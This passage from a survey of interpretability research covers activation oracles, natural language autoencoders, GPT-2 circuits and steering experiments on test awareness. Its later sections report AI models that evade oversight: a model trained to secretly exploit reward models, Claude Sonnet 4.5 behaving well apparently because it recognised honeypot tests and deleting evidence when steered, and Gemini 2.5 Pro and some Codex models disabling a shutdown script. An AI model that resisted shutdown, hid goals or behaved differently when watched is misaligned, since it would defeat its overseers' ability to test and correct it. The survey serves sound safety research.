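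The paper also reports that the oracles are often wrong and answer even when their confidence is low, because they were never trained to express uncertainty. A less obvious problem is text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and answers from that, as anyone with the text could have done. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave a model only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food.

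The oracles for open models got about 14% of these answers right, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. The oracles therefore extracted some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. The errors may be partly due to the fine-tuned models. These models could answer over 80% of open questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not have held the facts in a robust form.

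Other tests have been less encouraging. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some tasks, a model given the original text did as well as one given the activations, so success on those tasks does not show that a method reads anything beyond the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that released oracles for Qwen3, a family of open models, often gave answers too vague to disprove and confidently made up details when pressed for specifics. It attributes many of their apparent successes to text inversion, since much of their training consists of predicting nearby words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, including better training conversations and combining activations from several layers.

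### Rebuilding an activation from text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which, unlike an oracle, needs neither questions nor known answers to train on. The NLA is built from two copies of the model under study. The "verbalizer" turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs of text, and the "reconstructor" sees only that text and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the activation. The NLA resembles a sparse autoencoder with English in place of the list of features.

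Training is meant to minimise $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error. Texts that allow a more accurate reconstruction earn the verbalizer a higher reward.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to what the activation represents. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from the style of these summaries.

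They measured success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{E\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and finished at 0.6 to 0.8.

NLA texts have already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian well before the model began to write in it, so the researchers suspected that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated replies. They looked and found such examples.

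The researchers also used the texts for control. After Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit and related words to fit a mouse instead, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Steering with the difference between the two made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

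They then returned to the model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to secretly exploit reward models. AI agents with an NLA could discover this goal without access to the training data, which earlier tools, including SAEs, had not reliably allowed. The NLA helped the agents connect the model's odd habits to the goal, but it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

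### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the texts for false claims about what the model had been reading. For example, the NLA's text for a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about a passage's general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

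They also checked for hidden codes, since two models trained together might start using words in ways nobody else would understand. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. This suggests most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three other models and got a worse result, with the share of unsupported claims rising as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. In all four, the passage contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. For example, where one passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, an NLA in their study supplied "Kristopher Ellis" and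 "Tracy Ellzell".

The same texts were very good for prediction. A language model that read only a text from one of the released NLAs could pick the passage's true continuation out of ten at least 96% of the time. (The 75% may also be a little harsh on the NLAs. The judge compared claims only with the passage, so a correct remark about what the model was going to write next could count as unsupported.)

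Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, offers a reason why texts can reconstruct well despite so many false details. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from one of the released NLAs with a false alternative and found that reconstruction got detectably worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive, but reconstruction evidently relies mostly on the gist.

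Dingeto also found private codes in small models that he trained on made-up stories, where he knew exactly what was true. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on certain false statements. A second reconstructor, which had not trained with that verbalizer, was mostly unaffected by them. A faithful paraphrase would preserve a false statement, so the tests in the Anthropic paper could miss such a code.

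The reward can also fail to credit information that is true. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and has a length of one. The text "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But Lek and colleagues show that the lowest expected error a reconstructor can achieve is

$$2-2\lVert\mu\rVert,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that the text leaves possible. Left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The best possible error is therefore 2 with or without the text, and the verbalizer gains nothing by writing it. Lek and colleagues changed the training to reward this kind of information too. Their version kept much of the gain in predictive usefulness while unsupported claims grew less.

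### Identifying a state without explaining it

Anyone can catch a false claim about a passage by rereading it, but claims about what the model is doing are much harder to check. In an example from Šekrst and Geld, a text describes an activation as occurring with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not either claim was true.

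Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer is a black box, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular statement. It is also a full language model, so it could infer and describe things that the activation does not contain. A linear probe is far less able to do this, and its weights show how much each number in the activation contributed to the result. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, similarly objects that oracles are a learned interface to activations and not obviously an explanation of them.

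Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was worded more strongly than the paper. Its subtitle is "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", and someone who read only the announcement could easily take a sentence from an NLA as a report of what Claude was thinking.

### Leads to check by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that NLAs are most useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers should then test in other ways. They recommend reading the texts for recurring themes and distrusting single details. In one case, the researchers told Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate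 method for tracing the influence of features supported this.

As with SAE features used for discovery, a wrong lead does little harm here. The faulty training examples behind the Russian replies would be just as real if they had been found by a lucky guess.

Šekrst and Geld object that such tests are least available where people most want to use NLAs, such as when a model may be hiding a goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for instance, used NLAs to look for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Signs of suspicion appeared more often in test conversations than in ordinary use, and tended to be rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But the same pattern would appear if the activations tracked only how artificial a prompt looked, whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

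Woodward argues that an explanation should help people answer what-if questions. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether these tools do. They began with odd behaviour in real conversations and changed the prompts to see what affected it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30.

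An AI agent then read each conversation and estimated whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of these tools improved the predictions, for either of the two main models studied or with any of the three AI systems used as the agent. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when a change did alter the behaviour, the NLA's texts stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

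The researchers did not let the agents edit the prompts, since that would have given away the answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence against reading the texts as explanations than against using them for leads, because an investigator who repeatedly saw "max" and "min" in an NLA's texts could rename the inputs and run the model again.

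## Circuits offered as explanations

A natural language autoencoder's description of a model's activations may include both a cause and its effect but leave out the steps between them. Researchers who study circuits try to find those steps. They look for the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, work out what each part does, and trace the path from input to output. Their stated aim is explanation, so we can judge their results by how well they explain the behaviour.

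### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must be about the model itself, the network that assigns probabilities to the next token, rather than the product around it, with its search tools and written reasoning. It must refer to things that are really in the network, not just useful fictions. It must be causal, tracing every step from input to output without gaps. It must also be possible for an experiment to show that the explanation is false.

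These conditions rule out many possible explanations. A correlation between certain activations and refusals is not a causal step, and "the model refuses in order to protect people" gives a purpose instead of a process. Even a deduction from general laws, which Hempel and Oppenheim would have accepted, does not qualify unless it describes the causal chain.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that a network that generalises contains explanations of this kind. Memorised answers don't help with new cases, so a network that does well on new cases must have learned regularities from its training data and developed some structure that uses them. On their view, the steps by which this structure turns an input into an output are already an explanation of the output, and the researcher's job is to extract it.

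An account of a model is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. For example, suppose one pupil works out 17 × 23 by long multiplication, and another notices that it equals 20² − 3². Both get 391. A description of long multiplication would predict the second pupil's answers but be wrong about how she got them.

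The argument makes it likely that there is structure to find, but not that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, but they do not argue for it. The structure also need not match the world. The orbit transformer made excellent forecasts for new solar systems without using Newton's law, so a true account of its steps would explain the forecasts but not the orbits.

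### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt at a complete circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

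A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the remaining one. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 does something similar with 26 of its 144 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. They sorted those 26 heads into seven kinds.

| Kind of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
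| Duplicate token | At the second "John", finds the first one and passes on its position |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | Uses that information to signal, at the second "John", that the name is a repeat |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | Carries the signal to the end of the sentence and turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Reads from the remaining name, "Mary", and raises its score |
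| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it reads from |
| Backup name mover | Takes over the copying if the name movers stop working |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". They then reran the original, but replaced what one head sent directly to the output with what it had sent on the copy. If the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank, that head had been supplying useful information. The three heads that stood out were the name movers. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers tested them on many single names. The name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average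 head.

Next they patched what each earlier head sent to the name movers. Four heads affected where the name movers read from, and patching all four at once made the name movers read more from "John". They repeated the process to find the heads that feed those four.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on which name was repeated or where it first appeared. When they patched in signals from sentences with the names in different positions, this did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions, the damage was less than 8%. So these heads mainly pass on a position rather than the name itself.

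This circuit is much closer to an explanation than a steering direction is, because it names intermediate steps that researchers can change one at a time. It also suggests when the model should make mistakes. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, the model should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary having a good day, just before the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They admit that somebody could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

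### Testing a circuit by taking the rest away

To test whether their account of the 26 heads was correct and complete, Wang and colleagues switched off all the other heads by mean ablation, which fixes each head's output at its average. They took the averages over sentences with three unrelated names, so the ablated heads still carried information about the grammar but not about which name was repeated. The 26 heads alone still produced 87% of the original gap between the names.

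But this test could miss a spare mechanism. If a model had two copies of the same circuit, either copy would pass on its own. Wang and colleagues therefore removed sets of heads $K$ from both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and compared the gaps that remained:

$$\lvert F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\rvert.$$

Here $F$ is the average gap between the two names' logits. If the circuit is complete, the difference should be small for every $K$. It was small when they removed heads at random or one whole kind at a time. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's gap of 3.56. The account also leaves out the MLPs, the layers of neurons between the attention layers. The model could still do the task with any one MLP after the first removed, but not with all of them removed.

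The result of a test like this depends on what researchers replace the removed parts with. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 neurons that mattered when a small Qwen model chose between two cities as a country's capital. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero barely changed it. But when Yavuz gave the original 12 neurons the values they had on questions about other countries, the preference hardly changed. Their activations were almost the same for every question, so they seem to supply a constant that the model needs rather than information about any particular country.

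Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turned this kind of replacement into a general test. Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part C does nothing useful, and part D combines the results from A and B. If so, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows, at every step simultaneously, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

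Redwood tried this on a small transformer that judges whether brackets balance. On a scale where the normal network scores 100% and shuffled labels score 0%, two partial versions of Redwood's account scored 88% and 84%, and the most detailed version scored 72%. In another small model, Redwood tested an account of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. The simple textbook account recovered only 35% of the performance. The account recovered 86% after the researchers added more pathways, such as letting the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one.

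Causal scrubbing can reject a wrong hypothesis, but it can't guarantee that a surviving one is right. If every French passage in the data is a recipe, a French detector and a recipe detector will score the same. An incomplete account can also score too well if it leaves out parts that lower performance, such as the negative name movers.

Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both causal scrubbing and the GPT-2 circuit, later wrote that causal scrubbing's main contribution had been negative results. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and Redwood gave up interpretability work partly for this reason. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had confirmed some explanations of tiny networks, including one that does modular arithmetic.

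More recent work has found other ways for circuits to look better than they are. A circuit is usually defined as a list of connections, but many researchers test it by including every outgoing connection of each part on the list. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied circuits for six tasks in five models. Removing the heads and MLPs in a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by about as much as removing those in another task's circuit, so damage from removing a circuit is weak evidence that the circuit is specific to the task. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific, but much less consistent within a task.

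### A model built to be read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to find by training small transformers on Python code and forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (the individual numbers that layers pass along), which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels.

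The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close a list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The circuit does this in three steps:

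1. Each opening bracket turns on a "bracket detector".
2. An attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far, and this average stands for how deeply the list is nested.
3. A second head applies a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model writes "]]".

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But the average falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It should also mistake a flat list for a nested one if the list follows a comment with a stray opening bracket.

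Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the full model, not just in the circuit. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the explanation correctly predicted what the model would do on inputs that the researchers had not used to find it. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may be averaging too, although different mechanisms can fail in the same way.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao compares these results with Wang's 2022 circuit, which has over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and leaves the MLPs unexplained. Gao says the new method explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new circuits, because the team chose the three they interpreted by hand for their apparent simplicity, and the description of the bracket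 circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. As Gao acknowledges, the team also made new models instead of explaining an existing one.

That is the main drawback for a reader who wants to understand a model that people actually use. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match frontier models. The researchers have started to connect the two kinds of model with "bridges", which translate activations from one to the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for whether a quotation mark is single or double and translated the change into an ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. This shows control over the ordinary model, but not that it takes the same steps as the sparse one. The sparse models may be readable beyond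 a few chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights have a meaning of their own, far more than in ordinary models.

Even these circuits don't pass causal scrubbing. Gao and colleagues say that values with supposedly the same meaning are not always interchangeable, and that fixing the unimportant parts at their averages is much easier than letting them take any of their usual values. In his own essay, Gao says that every existing interpretability technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He doesn't say which metrics he means. One strict test he suggests would replace a model's activations with values calculated from the explanation alone, and a single gap in the explanation could ruin the result. A zero on such a test would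 show that the explanation is incomplete, but the bracket circuit could still be right about why long lists fail.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute "exclusive or", where the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer yes if only the first is true. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer yes if one of these is true.

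The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that did the task perfectly. Each could be consistently interpreted as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 interpretations in total. They also searched the network for places that matched either of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 places altogether, even when the researchers swapped values between inputs, as Wu, Geiger and colleagues recommend.

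Most of these explanations are incompatible, because they give different steps or put the same steps in different places. Such ambiguity might be expected from a task with only four basic inputs, which provide little evidence to rule explanations out. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but making the hidden layers larger increased it. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five.

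In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2. They searched for circuits that do the Mary and John task and overlap as little as possible. They found two, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time. The circuits shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of the distinct connections across the two. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways of doing the task, not *the* mechanism.

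Their own figures are a reason for some caution about that conclusion. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though nearly all of the second circuit was still there. Either the 96 shared connections matter a great deal, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. In that case, the circuit shows what part of GPT-2 can do alone, which may not be what that part does in the intact model.

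Makou and colleagues argue that different-looking circuits can carry out the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two rules. Chen's team looked for circuits with as little overlap as possible and Makou's did not, so both findings could be right.

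Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation need not be unique, as long as it helps people to predict or control the model. But accepting this view would mean judging circuits by prediction and control, and giving up the claim that they explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that there is only one correct account of a model's internal steps, which a faithful explanation approximates.

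Woodward's view suggests a less demanding answer, that two accounts can both be true if they answer different questions or agree about the result of every intervention. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, a case Méloux and colleagues mention. If two accounts of a network disagree about some intervention, at least one is wrong, and a researcher can carry out that intervention to find out which. When thousands of accounts pass the usual tests, however, passing them is poor evidence that an account is the right one.

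### Too much for one person to know

The first commenter on Gao's essay raised a different objection, that large models absorb a lot of the world's detail and no person could hold it all. Answering one question at a time doesn't help much, the commenter argued, because being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter once hoped that good but inconclusive arguments would be enough, but became less hopeful because of things like backup heads and negative heads.

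Gao and colleagues accept part of this. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and say some behaviour may have no simple description. Gao still thinks full understanding is a worthwhile research goal.

A more modest reply is that a partial explanation can still explain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that the right scale depends on what the explanation is for. Hooke's law, for example, explains only within a limited range. The account of the bracket circuit covers a tiny part of one small model, but the researchers used it to predict which lists the model would close wrongly, and anyone with the model can check those predictions.

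A partial account can't support a claim that something never happens. Somebody who knew only about the three name movers could correctly say how GPT-2 usually arrives at "Mary". They would also expect the model to fail without those heads, but when Wang and colleagues removed all three, the gap between the two names' logits shrank by only 5%. Similarly, finding and removing the circuit behind one kind of deception would not show that the model will never deceive.

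## Steering against test awareness, and the dispute over aims

Developers have to decide whether to release a model long before anyone could trace all its circuits, so they rely mostly on tests of its behaviour. Many of these tests put the model in a made-up situation in which it could do something harmful. In one, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students. It learns from emails that a scan may soon find the leak, and that nobody will log changes during a maintenance window. Testers then check whether it deletes the evidence.

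In 2025 the results of such tests became harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety, covers 100 scenarios of this kind, which researchers call honeypots. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took a harmful action in about 11% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no harmful actions, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that it might be facing a test.

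Models rarely do anything harmful after saying they suspect a test. The perfect score could therefore mean that the new model was better behaved, or that it behaved well because it recognised the tests. Anthropic could have discarded the replies that mentioned this suspicion and scored the rest, but that would work only if the model always mentioned its suspicions.

### Subtracting test awareness

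The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Sonnet 4.5's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the finished one. On the honeypots, the feature whose activity grew most was one for fake or suspicious content. They measured it only while the model read the scenario, so the growth did not come from the model's remarks about tests. The ability to spot tests may not have been new, since an early version of Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as previous models when the UK AI Security Institute asked it to tell tests from real use. But it brought up the subject unprompted 16.6% of the time in the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4.

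Anthropic's researchers then chose 14 directions that might represent test awareness. Ten were features from the sparse autoencoder. They computed the other four from pairs of short prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

The researchers subtracted one direction at a time from the model's activations while it worked through the honeypots. Subtracting any of these directions made the model remark on tests less often. Subtracting some of them also led it to take harmful actions, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. For most directions, the rate of harmful actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%. Ten randomly chosen features, subtracted at the same strength as the other features, reduced the remarks less and led to no harmful actions.

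In the scenario about the leaked techniques, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the evidence, without mentioning a test. When the researchers subtracted a direction representing undergoing a test rather than having a conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

The effect was different on other tests.

| Test | Model remarked on a test | Harmful actions without steering | Harmful actions with steering |
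|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging a rival AI's research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concludes that test awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, but that the model also became better behaved in other ways.

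### What the 8% shows

The experiment supports a causal claim by the standard that Joshi and colleagues apply to refusal, because changing the activations along some of these directions changes how often the model misbehaves on some tests. The experiment also gave Anthropic a good reason not to take the 0% at face value.

The cause of the harmful actions is less clear. A direction may combine test awareness with something about ethics, so subtracting it removes both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad conduct, but can't rule it out. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, whereas unsteered models that misbehave usually do discuss it. The random features are only a partial check on this, because they were matched in strength to the other features but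 not to the four directions from paired prompts, one of which produced the deletion.

The 8% doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use either. It is the highest of 14 results, and nobody knows which direction, if any, makes the model treat an invented scenario as it would treat a real one. The 0% is also imprecise, because a model that misbehaves in 3% of such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without misbehaving ($0.97^{100}\approx0.05$).

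Researchers can check the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently in tests. With a model like that, researchers can see whether steering during a test restores the model's usual behaviour.

The case soon became a standard example, though it was retold in slightly stronger terms than Anthropic had used. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that Sonnet 4.5 had been deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass, and that the tests were measuring test awareness instead of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Anthropic's researchers found no evidence that the model was trying to fool them, and suspected that recognising a test simply makes its ethical principles more prominent. The steering experiment can't distinguish between these accounts, because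 both imply that the model will behave worse when it is less aware of being tested.

### Later system cards

Test awareness was still a problem in October 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. In a system card passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says it did not publish the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in a real emergency. It says the model often said that it recognised the tests, and probably recognised them at other times too.

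In 2026 Anthropic continued to look for test awareness inside its models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate section on "white-box" analysis, which examines a model's internals. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the researchers searched the activations for test awareness that the model had not put into words, then studied what happened when they suppressed it. They used similar techniques on Claude Opus 4.7.

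In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests significantly more often than its predecessors did, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance, in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

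### Judging interpretability by tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team used the Sonnet 4.5 story to introduce a change of direction. It had dropped the goal of near-complete reverse-engineering of networks and now planned to work on whatever would most help people prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. It would measure its progress with proxy tasks.

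A proxy task is a measurable task that stands in for a goal nobody can test directly. For example, suppressing test awareness in a current model could be a proxy task for finding out how a future model will behave when it knows that nobody is testing it. The team asks whether success on a proxy task would convince them that they were closer to the goal. They think they lost much of 2024 by not asking this about sparse autoencoders. They kept reducing the reconstruction error without knowing how small it had to be, and learned more once they tried to use the features for practical tasks.

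They also advise researchers to try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading a model's written reasoning. They note that sparse autoencoders worked no better against test awareness than simple steering, although researchers had worked on them partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was not interpretability by the team's own definitions, because Anthropic used the model's internals mainly for control and not for understanding. This raises the worry that proxy tasks will reward control and neglect explanation. The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding, and cites the game in which researchers had to discover a model's hidden goal. A simpler test is to use an explanation to predict what a new change will do, then make the change to check.

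Their own example concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seemed to resist shutdown. While solving maths problems in a command-line environment, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown before it had finished them all. The environment also contained the shutdown script. The model sometimes disabled the script, even when its instructions included "please let us shut you down", which looks a lot like self-preservation.

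The team investigated the behaviour without needing to look at the model's activations. They began by reading its written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused by two instructions it could not follow together, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. If so, telling it which instruction took priority should stop the behaviour. They added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, and the model complied every time.

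By Woodward's standard this is an explanation, because it correctly predicts what the model would have done under different instructions, but it is a limited one. The model's written reasoning alone would have been weaker evidence, because such reasoning can be misleading. The account does not explain why the model put the maths first on some runs and not on others. A model with some tendency to keep itself running might also obey such an emphatic instruction. The account also does not cover every model, since Palisade, a research group that studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

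### Fixes that nobody understands

Leo Gao wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* partly in answer to this shift, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI. He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by adding lines that print a program's values as it runs. Each run provides a little information, and the picture that builds up may be wrong. A debugger lets the programmer look inside the running program and may reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao thinks knowledge of mechanisms would help most when researchers can't distinguish two hypotheses from behaviour alone, for example when a model may be scheming (secretly working against its developers).

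Gao also worries about fixes that nobody understands. A person who repairs software by switching settings until it works has no idea when it will break again. Similarly, a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working on a new model without warning. Someone who knows why the method works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it. Gao expects future systems to be very different from current ones, so he wants knowledge that will carry over to them.

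The Sonnet 4.5 experiment partly supports him. The researchers set the steering strength by trial and error, and had to reduce it in longer conversations. They can only guess why some directions led to harmful actions and others did not, so it is hard to predict what the same procedure would do to another model. Still, a warning that tests make a model look too good is useful even if nobody fully understands the method.

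The DeepMind team has a different view of what will carry over. It expects dangerous systems, if they arrive soon, to be fairly similar to current language models, so it prefers to study the newest models available. It considers GPT-2 and specially built toy models too remote unless a project has a convincing link to a real goal. Gao thinks that fully interpreting a model like GPT-1 would teach researchers a lot about how to interpret GPT-2. There is little evidence for either view. The bracket circuit's mistake on long lists also appeared in ordinary models, but those were of similar ability.

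The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. The commenter who told Gao that full understanding was unattainable also thought Gao's kind of work was more likely to apply to very different future systems, and wanted it to continue. The DeepMind team calls reverse-engineering "one bet among many".

### Curiosity and basic science

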